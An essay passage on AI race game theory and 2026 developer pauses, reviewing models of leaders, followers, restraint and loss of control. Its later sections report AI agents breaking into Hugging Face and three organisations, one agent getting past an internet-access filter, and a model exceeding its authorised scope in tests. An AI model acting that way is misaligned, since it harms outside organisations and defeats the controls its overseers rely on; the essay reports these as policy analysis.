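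Both sides could have done better than by going to war. The leader expects 0.6 × 1,000 − 10 = 590 from the war. If it gave the follower 40 units a year instead, the follower would get 400 in total and the leader 600. The leader might promise this sincerely, but from the second year nobody could force it to keep the promise.

The follower's decision depends on how fast its chance of winning is falling. Suppose it will fall only to 38 per cent next year and then stay there. A war next year, with nine years left to fight over, would be worth 0.38 × 900 − 10 = 332 to the follower. The leader will have to offer at least that much next year, so giving the follower 58 this year is enough to keep the peace now. In this example, the follower attacks only if its chance of winning is about to fall below a third. A leader that has been far ahead for a long time may therefore be safer than one that is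 only now pulling away.

A follower that expects to have no chance later will attack only if a war now would do it less than 300 in damage. A nuclear war would surely do more than that, so a nuclear-armed leader has some protection. But the follower might accept the damage from sabotage or a small attack if it thinks the fighting will stay limited.

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it held back, as it had with the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

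### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against a US race to superintelligence by pointing to the danger of preventive attack. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions made by supporters of a race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence, and it might be rational for them to attack it.

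They find three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of a great-power war, and doubt that any of them holds. China might not have realised how important superintelligence is, but then China would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might keep its progress secret, but a project that used so much electricity and equipment would be hard to hide. Or China might think its own chance of winning was too good to risk a war, but this would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety.

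This is a problem for the view that a leader can safely exercise restraint, because a losing follower can attack during the time that a lead provides for safety work. A leader may have to choose between having that time and keeping its rival hopeful enough not to attack.

Better security, which Parrack and others recommend to protect a lead, creates a similar dilemma. China can keep up without fighting if it can steal American research, so preventing theft gives it more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman add that strict security would probably mean putting the project in fewer places, which would make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

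They also argue that loss of control is more worrying if AI can give one side a decisive advantage. A system that could defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's. A decisive advantage would probably require a sudden leap, because gradual improvement would give rivals time to match the leader or interfere. A sudden leap would leave researchers very little time to check whether their methods of control still worked.

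Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if neither builds superintelligence and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the other state holds back, the expected payoff is 10p for holding back and 2p + (1 − p) for racing, so holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth. If these payoffs are right, a state needs only a little trust to hold back, and inspections can be far from perfect.

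But the result depends on racing alone being worth only 2. If it were worth 11, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and trust would not help. A government that expected to finish before anyone could stop it, and to keep control of the system, might well value racing alone that highly. The example also gives both states the same payoffs, so it does not show how a large gap between the states would affect them. Katzke and Futerman explain why a state that distrusts its rival might race. Suppose the United States thinks its own system would have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, but that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will race.

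They also cite a war game in which players who had fallen behind regularly went to war with the leader. This is weak evidence, since starting a war in a game has no real consequences for the players. Their argument works best against somebody who thinks a decisive advantage is coming and everybody can see it coming. It works less well against a company that only wants to sell a better product, because the company doesn't assume either of those things.

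### Confederacy and secret machination

Several weak states could combine against a strong one, as Hobbes's weak men do. Suppose the leader has 40 units of strength and three followers have 20 each. In Hirshleifer's formula with decisiveness m = 2, the leader's odds against one follower are (40/20)² = 4 to 1, so it wins 80 per cent of the time. Against all three together, it wins about 31 per cent of the time. If it persuades one of them to change sides, its chance rises to about 69 per cent.

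Katzke and Futerman therefore require a decisive advantage to be large enough to defeat every plausible coalition, which is much harder than defeating the next strongest state. But coalitions are difficult to hold together. Each member wants the others to take the risk, and the leader can offer any of them a better deal, as it would under Amodei's entente strategy. AI capability may also be harder to combine than armies, because even if states pool their chips, three copies of a mediocre model may not match one excellent model.

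Some weaker states can hurt the leader without fighting. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced ones. Taiwan or the Netherlands could slow an American project by withholding these supplies. This would work however good the American models were, but only until the United States could make the chips and machines itself. Both states are unlikely to try, because they depend on the United States for their security and much of their trade.

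In AI competition, the closest equivalent to Hobbes's "secret machination" is stealing the leader's model. A thief gains more when the gap is larger, because stealing a model that is two years ahead saves two years of work. A follower can also imitate the leader by studying its published research and the behaviour of its products. But theft only helps a follower catch up, whereas Hobbes's weakest man could kill the strongest. A stolen model also starts to go out of date at once, and the thief needs enough chips to run it.

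Advanced AI could restore Hobbes's equality in something like its original form, by letting a few people kill a great many. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had limited expertise, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could help such a group make a biological weapon, which might spread by itself. The leader in AI would be as exposed as anyone, and its lead would not help it deter a group with no territory or data centres to threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to keep chips and dangerous models away from such groups, which is in the interest of both leader and follower.

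### Losing control as a threat

A follower might try to exploit the shared risk of losing control of AI by threatening to race without precautions unless the leader slows down or shares its technology. But carrying out the threat would endanger the follower too, so the leader has to judge whether the follower would do it.

Suppose that recklessness gives a follower that would otherwise lose a chance w of winning and a chance q of causing a disaster. With enmity e, it would rather be reckless than lose if

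q + (1 − q − w)e < e, or equivalently e > q/(q + w).

If the follower has a 10 per cent chance of winning and the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, the threat is credible if e is above 0.5. If the follower's chance of winning is 1 per cent, e has to be above about 0.91. If it has no chance of winning, the threat is credible only if it considers losing worse than a disaster. So the threat becomes less credible as the gap widens, unlike the threat of nuclear retaliation, which does not depend on how good the follower's AI is.

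Some governments might be desperate enough to risk losing control of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and think that officials in a race might accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control. They contrast this with the first atomic test, when some physicists feared the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, set the acceptable risk at three in a million. A 10 per cent risk is more than thirty thousand times as high.

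A follower can also cause a disaster without threatening one, by being careless or overconfident. Its ability to do so depends on how capable its system is, not on how far ahead the leader is. A model that is dangerous when the leader builds it may be just as dangerous when the follower builds it two years later. The two-year lead helps only if the leader uses it to prepare defences or persuade the follower to be careful.

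### Could a decisive lead end the danger?

A sufficiently large lead might remove all these vulnerabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AI weapons that would leave a rival's nuclear deterrent intact from those that would give one state a monopoly of power. The second kind might include sensors that reveal submarines, a way of finding every mobile missile launcher, or an effective missile defence. Superintelligence might also protect the leader's computers from sabotage, catch spies, and detect a rival's dangerous project before it got out of control. The leader would then have the decisive strategic advantage that Bostrom described, and Hobbes's argument from equality would no longer apply to it.

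A leader could in principle protect itself from its followers, but it would have to close off nearly every route of attack at once. Suppose there are five ways to do it terrible harm, and it has a 90 per cent chance of closing off each one. If these chances are independent, it closes off all five only about 59 per cent of the time. They may not be independent, since a system that can solve one of these problems might also solve the rest. But the followers would also be adapting, and attempts at complete protection have failed before. The American Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s was meant to make nuclear missiles obsolete, and never came close despite heavy spending.

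The leader would also have to survive until its protection was ready, and followers that expected that protection would have the strongest reason to attack just before it was in place.

Even a leader that had become invulnerable might not know it. It could test a missile defence against its own missiles, but it would have to start a war to find out whether it had located every enemy submarine. A cautious government would probably keep acting as if it could still lose a city, while a reckless one might start the war and find that it was still vulnerable.

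## How the size of the gap changes the prediction

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a state's own interest. In the model, the leader may hold back, the follower may act recklessly, or both may race at full speed, depending on how far ahead the leader is and how much both sides fear a disaster. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

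### Racing or pausing

In the model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so its system is certain to be safe if it wins. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. Roussel and colleagues base this figure loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

A state that wins safely gets 1, and its rival gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If control is lost, both get −C. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy, but here C has no upper limit. If W = 1, the loser gets 0, and a state with C = 2 would accept up to a one in three chance of disaster in exchange for an otherwise certain win. With C = 5, it would accept up to one in six.

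The chance of winning depends on the capability gap, Δ, and on uncertainty, σ. If both states race or neither does, the leader's odds are exp(Δ/σ) to 1. With a gap of 0.2 and σ = 0.1, they are about 7.4 to 1, which gives the leader an 88 per cent chance. Racing helps a state as much as an extra 0.15 of capability would, so if only the follower races, the effective gap shrinks to 0.05 and the leader's chance falls to 62 per cent.

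Each state has one threshold for C above which it pauses if its rival pauses, and another above which it pauses even if its rival races. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B = 0.15/σ. The state pauses against a pausing rival if

C > (W/0.15)(1 − exp(−B))q − 1,

and against a racing rival if

C > (0.85W/0.15)(exp(B) − 1)q − 1.

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the right-hand sides are about 5.18q − 1 and 19.73q − 1.

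| | Either state, no gap | Leader, gap of 0.2 | Follower, gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's chance of winning (q) | 50% | 12% | 88% |
| Pauses against a pausing rival if C is above | 1.59 | −0.38 | 3.56 |
| Pauses against a racing rival if C is above | 8.86 | 1.35 | 16.38 |

The negative number means the leader would pause against a pausing follower even if a disaster were no worse than losing. The follower's thresholds are much higher because it will probably lose if it is careful.

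When C = 2 and the states are level, they are in an assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. If C stays at 2 but the gap is 0.2, trust no longer matters, because the leader pauses and the follower races regardless of what the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this world Subversion.

If the leader pauses, the follower expects a payoff of 0.21 from racing and 0.12 from pausing, so it races. If the follower races, the leader expects 0.51 from pausing and 0.45 from racing, so it pauses. The leader's pause reduces the chance of disaster to about 6 per cent, from the 15 per cent it would be if both raced. But two evenly matched states that trusted each other would face no such danger.

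If C = 5, the same gap has the opposite effect. States with no gap between them still need to trust each other, because each would race if it expected the other to. With a gap of 0.2, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower then prefers to pause too. Mutual pausing is the only equilibrium in this world, which Roussel and colleagues call Safe Harmony. In their fourth world, Preemption, mutual racing is the only equilibrium.

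The effect of the gap is not always gradual, as more sizes of gap show.

| Gap | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both race | Both race or both pause | Both race or both pause |
| 0.1 | Both race | Both race | Both pause |
| 0.2 | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
| 0.3 | Leader pauses, follower races | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |

In the middle column, a small lead is worse than none. A follower that is 0.1 behind will no longer wait for the leader to win, but the leader is not far enough ahead to pause while the follower races. At C = 2, mutual pausing is possible only if the gap is below about 0.03, and the leader starts to pause on its own only when the gap reaches about 0.17, so both race in between. Whatever the value of C, there is no world of Trust once the gap is above about 0.134. At that gap, the leader would win 79 per cent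 of the time if both made the same choice.

More uncertainty favors pausing, because racing then improves a state's chances less. If σ doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, both states pause when C = 2 and the gap is 0.2. A smaller winner's advantage would have the same effect, but with σ at 0.1, W would have to fall below about 0.66 before the follower paused.

These results support a moratorium less than they seem to. Roussel and colleagues describe pausing as a temporary halt, but in their equations a state that pauses can still win. If both states pause, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time at a gap of 0.2. This is more like two careful development projects than a ban. If the leader really stopped work, a follower that kept racing would eventually finish first, so the leader would have much more to fear from stopping alone than from pausing alone in the model. The follower might also find a real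 ban more attractive than the model's pause, because the leader could not win while both had stopped.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly fear losing control. They cite opinion polls, the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023, and the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, which over 30,000 people signed. These are signs of concern, but C measures the harm of a disaster relative to the benefit of a safe win. A government that becomes more afraid of superintelligence because it seems more powerful may also want it more. Even if C rose from 1 to 3, only the leader's behaviour would change at a gap of 0.2.

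### When rivals can see the gap

Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know how far apart they are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied what happens when they do not. Their states choose any safety level from 0 to 1, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but a higher score only makes a state more likely to win. How much more likely depends on decisiveness, m, which is the same as 1/σ in the previous model. When m is very large, the higher score always wins, and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

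Suppose two evenly matched states have the same safety level, s, and enmity is 1, so losing is as bad as a disaster. If one state raises its safety by a small amount, d, it gains d/2 because it wins half the time. But its chance of winning falls by md/4, and a win is worth s, so it loses mds/4. The gain and loss are equal when s = 2/m. Evenly matched states therefore take full precautions if m is 2 or less, but cut their safety to 0.5 if m is 4 and to 0.2 if m is 10.

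The same reasoning gives the equilibrium when one state is ahead. The table shows the chance of disaster if both states can see the gap and enmity is 1.

| Decisiveness (m) | No gap | Gap of 0.3 | Gap of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 6% | 8% |
| 4 | 50% | 46% | 35% |
| 10 | 80% | 71% | 51% |
| Higher score always wins | 100% | 70% | 40% |

In a decisive race, a gap makes everybody safer. But when m is 2, level rivals already take every precaution, so a gap can only reduce safety. The leader remains fully careful, but a follower that is 0.3 behind cuts its safety to about 0.86 and still wins about 42 per cent of the time. A follower has more reason to gamble when it can beat a better rival by luck. The contrast between these cases partly reconciles Armstrong and colleagues, who consider equality the most dangerous case, with Stafford and colleagues, who think a hostile follower close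 behind can be worse.

Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for states to know about the gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which both capabilities are public, in which each state knows only its own, and in which neither state knows even its own. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability. In one of their examples, where enmity is 0.9 and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, public capabilities are safer than private ones if decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous if it is above.

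Making capabilities public raises the risk of disaster most when the higher score always wins and capabilities vary widely. If capabilities range from 0 to 3 and enmity is again 0.9, the average chance of disaster is 27 per cent when they are public and 13 per cent when they are private. When capabilities are public, a race is dangerous whenever the two states are closely matched, even if both are very capable. When they are private, a very capable state takes more precautions because it expects to be ahead, so the danger comes mainly from races between weak states. When luck matters more, a state gains less from taking fewer precautions in a close race, and the main danger is a weak state that hurries because it does not know its rival's capability.

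If decisiveness rises as a technology nears completion, openness could help early in a race and do harm later. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this happened with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and it spent heavily to finish first.

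During the Cold War, the United States reacted to two perceived Soviet leads, a large one in missiles and a small one in satellites. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own intercontinental missiles. By the time it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The satellite lead was real but small. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and the United States put up its own satellite four months later.

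The two cases illustrate the argument but don't test it well. In the missile race, the Americans were misled about their position, whereas states in the model may be uninformed but never hold systematically wrong beliefs. The danger in that race was also nuclear war, not an accident during development. The response to Sputnik shows that a visible gap can make a follower hurry, but it doesn't show that the follower accepted a greater risk of a disaster that would harm everybody.

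So far, only the winner's precautions have mattered. If the loser can also cause a disaster, both states become less careful, because each bears the full disadvantage of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. With enmity of 1 and both capabilities unknown, states that were taking less than full precautions would halve their safety level if the loser's precautions mattered as much as the winner's.

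### When one racer is enough to cause a disaster

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader may pause while the follower races, because pausing can prevent a disaster and the leader can still win. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) makes an assumption that removes this reason. Two equal countries choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that takes fewer precautions. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss, c, when AGI arrives, regardless of which country builds it.

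Suppose that being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20. If two equal countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, its chance rises to 75 per cent. Accelerating alone therefore adds 0.25 × 80 = 20 to a country's expected payoff, before subtracting the cost, c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 20 and in an assurance game if c is above 20.

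If its rival accelerates, a country incurs c whatever it does, as in Tan's model, so accelerating remains its best response however large c is. Mutual acceleration is therefore always an equilibrium, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model a high enough C rules it out.

Abraham and colleagues do not include a capability gap, but adding one would not make the leader hold back while the follower accelerates. Suppose the leader would be first 90 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, and 80 per cent if only the follower accelerated. If the follower accelerates, the leader can regain those 10 percentage points by accelerating too. Regaining them is worth 8 and adds no further loss, so the leader accelerates. A gap could still make it easier for both to hold back in the first place, because accelerating gains either side little when the result is nearly certain.

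In a repeated version, AGI might arrive in each round, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose c is 10, so a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, neither country wants to accelerate alone if restraint earns it at least about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference has to be at least 10. So restraint is harder to maintain when both sides think AGI is near. It may be hard even when AGI is far away, since a country or company that moves faster will often earn more from ordinary AI.

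The threat of permanent retaliation, in which both countries accelerate forever after either one does, can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely enough to arrive soon and mutual restraint benefits each country more than mutual acceleration. But neither country can punish cheating it does not detect, so Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification.

### Why the models disagree

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make stopping more attractive than it is in their model of pacing. Two firms start level, and each develops at full speed until it decides to stop for good. The danger comes from building new technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped. They keep earning from the technology they already have. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where it would want to stop even if its rival had already stopped. The firm that stops first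 falls behind, but it knows that the leader will soon have reason to stop too. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, racing forever can become an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain.

The table compares these models with those behind the four views of unequal competitors. It includes one experiment.

| Source | Choices and timing | What competitors know | Who suffers from a disaster | Leader | Follower |
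|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Safety level, once | Capabilities may be public or hidden | Everyone | Spends its lead on safety | Gains nothing by overtaking |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Safety level, once | Capabilities may be public, private or unknown | Everyone | Takes more precautions if the gap is public | Takes fewer |
| Roussel and colleagues | Race or pause, once | The gap | Everyone | Pauses sooner as C rises | Races unless C is high |
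| Abraham and colleagues | Accelerate or not, once or repeatedly | All payoffs; there is no gap | Everyone | Accelerates unless it can trust its rival and the cost is high | The same |
| Katzke and Futerman | Race or hold back, once | All payoffs; there is no gap | Everyone | Holds back if it trusts its rival | The same |
| Tan | When to deploy | That the rival will deploy | Everyone | Tries to deploy first | The same |
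| Stafford and colleagues | Wait or attempt, over many periods | Knowledge levels | Everyone | Is careful unless the follower makes waiting too dangerous | Gambles if it is close and hostile |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on pacing | Speed, at every moment | Progress, at once or after a lag | Everyone | Holds back if the hazard is high enough | Races until level |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | When to stop for good | Whether the rival has stopped, at once or later | Everyone | Soon stops if the follower has stopped | Stops if it expects the leader to follow |
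| Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues | Continue or quit, over many periods | Progress, at once or after a lag | No disaster | Continues | Quits unless it could leapfrog |
| Cabral | Research method, over many periods | The gap | No disaster | Copies the follower's method | Chooses a different one |
| Fernández Domingos and Han (experiment) | Safe or Unsafe, in every round | Past choices and progress | Only the participant who took the risk | Weak evidence of more care after Safe choices | Weak evidence of less care after Safe choices |
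| Hirshleifer | Divide resources between production and fighting | Resources | No disaster | Gains ground if fighting is decisive enough | Puts a larger share into fighting |
| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein | Prepare an attack or a defence | The lag and preparation times | No shared disaster | Attacks as soon as it can | Survives if its defence is ready in time |

Predictions about whether a leader will hold back against a racing follower differ mainly because researchers make different assumptions about who can cause a disaster. If the danger depends on the winner's precautions, as in the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Roussel and colleagues, a careful leader makes everyone safer by winning. If one careless competitor is enough to create the full danger, as Abraham and colleagues assume, a leader that holds back gives up its chance of winning and gets nothing in return. The second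 assumption seems more realistic when the follower is nearly as capable as the leader, while the first is better when the follower's system is still too weak to do much damage.

Armstrong and colleagues' model and the pacing model give different results for longer leads because only the first has a finish line. A lead could also be useful under an agreement to hold back. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that a follower that breaks such an agreement must first close the gap, which gives the leader time to respond. But a leader with more at stake may also need more time to respond.

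Followers quit in the patent models because research costs money and losing the race isn't dangerous. If they stay in a race that could end in disaster, whether they gamble depends on how much they fear the disaster and how often a weaker competitor wins by luck. Followers in Cabral's model take risks because copying the leader's method would never close the gap.

The risk in the experiment was private, so a player had no reason to fear a rival's accident or to race to prevent one. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies but keeps the risk private. If the risk were shared, the same follower might be more careful because it would have more to lose, or less careful because it would expect someone else to cause the disaster anyway.

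Models in which the leader can only race or pause cannot test the view that a leader presses for dominance. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader can improve its chances only by racing. It cannot bomb the follower's data centres, cut off its chip supply or use AI to disarm it. If the leader pauses, that shows only that racing is not worth the risk, and the same leader might still attack if it could.

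*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China that includes sabotage. Both would see the most economic growth if they cooperated, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. Adding pre-emptive strikes and the prospect of AGI "wonder weapons" makes the conflict worse, though a large enough shared risk could still create conditions for cooperation. The models of Hirshleifer and of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also include conflict, but they leave out the danger of losing control. To compare the case for restraint with the case for dominance, a model would need to let a leader stronger than its rival pause, race or attack, and make each choice affect the chance of a shared disaster.

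## What AI companies and governments have done

The models' predictions depend on the size of the gap, which varies widely in AI. The best American companies are often only weeks apart. The best Chinese models are usually some months behind the best American ones, and the United States has many times as much computing power as China. An American company can therefore have a comfortable lead over its foreign rivals but almost none over its domestic ones.

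### How unequal the competitors are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many AI tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year. The Decoder reports that after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times by June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. A company can lead for longer than this, because its new model sometimes overtakes its previous one. For example, OpenAI's o1 took the record among reasoning models from the company's own o1-mini.

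According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points in September 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so Astra's lead equaled less than two months of progress. Astra was ahead in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 was three points ahead in software engineering. Neither company had the "manifest" superiority that might make the other give up.

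Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months, so the leaders have probably been improving faster than usual. When leaders improve this quickly, a follower can be only a few months behind and still much less capable.

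In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested AI models on one dangerous ability, hacking. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind closed ones.

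The gap between open and closed models may not keep narrowing. In April 2026, UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, from two closed models. It warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will match them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October, though on different tests.

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI range from almost nothing to nine months. Epoch AI found that every record-holding model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In the spring of 2026, The Decoder reported that the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) considered DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and thought the gap was growing. But according to Business Today (2026), Stanford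 University's AI Index reported that the gap had "effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March.

The same gap can be described as a few per cent or as several months. On Epoch AI's index, open models trail the leaders by 8 points, which is only about 5 per cent of the leaders' score. The gap also depends on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied on tests by the evaluator Arena, in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat the best American models at designing the visible parts of websites. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly less capable at hacking than the newest leading models.

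By late November the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model scored 47. The article suggests the lag could reach nine months because Chinese developers were losing access to rented American chips and to the outputs of American models.

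The difference in computing power is much larger. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much as China, well above Parrack's estimate of nine times. China keeps up partly by learning from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that without this, China would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If so, a slowdown in American progress would also slow part of China's, and the United States could slow down for longer than the measured gap suggests without losing its lead.

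### What would count as evidence

If a lead makes restraint possible, we would expect leaders to be more careful than followers, especially when their lead is long. If followers gamble, the developers just behind the leader should cut the most corners. If leaders press for dominance, they should use their advantage to weaken their rivals as well as to improve their own systems. If the weak can destroy the strong, followers should threaten or harm leaders, on purpose or by accident.

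These predictions can all be partly true, and the same act can fit several of them. A leader's pause supports the restraint view only if the leader would not have paused without its lead. A company that stops training a system because the system has just attacked somebody might have stopped even if the company had been in last place.

### Anthropic's condition for pausing

One company, Anthropic, has written the restraint view into its rules. In February 2026 it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). It had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

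GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy. If Anthropic slowed down to add safeguards and others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because the admission could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

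The new rule is close to Hobbes's advice that nobody should disarm alone, except that it lets Anthropic pause alone if it has a significant lead. But only two index points separate the top two companies, and there is a new record-holder about every seven weeks, so Anthropic might seldom have such a lead when it needed to pause. A rival could also keep Anthropic from pausing, even unintentionally, just by staying close behind.

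Outsiders cannot easily tell when the condition applies, because Anthropic has to judge its lead over competitors whose best models may be unreleased. Other parts of the policy do not depend on a lead. Anthropic also publishes goals for its safety work. In April it reported meeting two of them, which were to start ambitious research projects and to review how its data retention rules could support better safeguards. Such work costs money but slows the company little or not at all.

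### The pauses of 2026

Later pauses in AI training had more to do with accidents than with any company's lead over its competitors. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

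Anthropic disclosed at the end of July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, says the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after a security failure. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and operation involving tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

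A few days later, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

| Restraint | What came before it | Developer's position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Its agents broke into Hugging Face | Close to Anthropic |
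| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments, August | Its models breached three organisations | Close to OpenAI |
| OpenAI pauses tool use by its most capable models, September | An agent got past internet restrictions | Close to Anthropic |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model exceeded its authorised scope in tests | Close to Anthropic |
| Meta delays its Muse model, 2026 | Safety and security concerns | Behind both |

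None of these developers had a long lead over its nearest competitor, so the restraint view does not explain why they stopped. Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing fits better because it allows for two evenly matched firms holding back together if the hazard is high enough. The summer's accidents gave both companies reason to think the hazard was higher than they had assumed.

The pauses also set the companies back very little. At 14 points a year, two weeks of lost progress is about half a point on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI did not stop all its work during the August pause. A company might accept that loss for reasons unrelated to any shared catastrophe. According to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking valuations of a trillion dollars in their stock market debuts. A company whose product breaks into other people's computers can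 expect trouble with customers, investors and courts, whatever its rank. These episodes are good evidence that developers will stop briefly when their own systems misbehave, but not that they would give up months for everybody's safety.

Delaying a release may not slow development. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that after Amodei called for slower progress, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. ChinaTalk likewise does not count a delayed release as pacing, since the developer can keep improving the model in private. Withholding a model protects customers from a bad product, but it makes the gap between developers harder for rivals to see.

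A lead over China may have made the pauses easier to accept. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that slowing down need not endanger Western dominance because China is too far behind. If the best Chinese model had been only a week behind, OpenAI's managers and the American government might have seen even a short pause as a serious risk. This explanation is plausible, but nobody can test it.

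### The replies to Amodei

The case for a longer slowdown rests on the same incidents. Amodei wrote in September that he had changed his mind over the previous few months because AI was advancing much faster, partly by helping to build its successors, and because systems like the agents that attacked Hugging Face were acting in ways their developers did not intend. He argues for restraint because of this danger, and says the American lead over China makes restraint possible.

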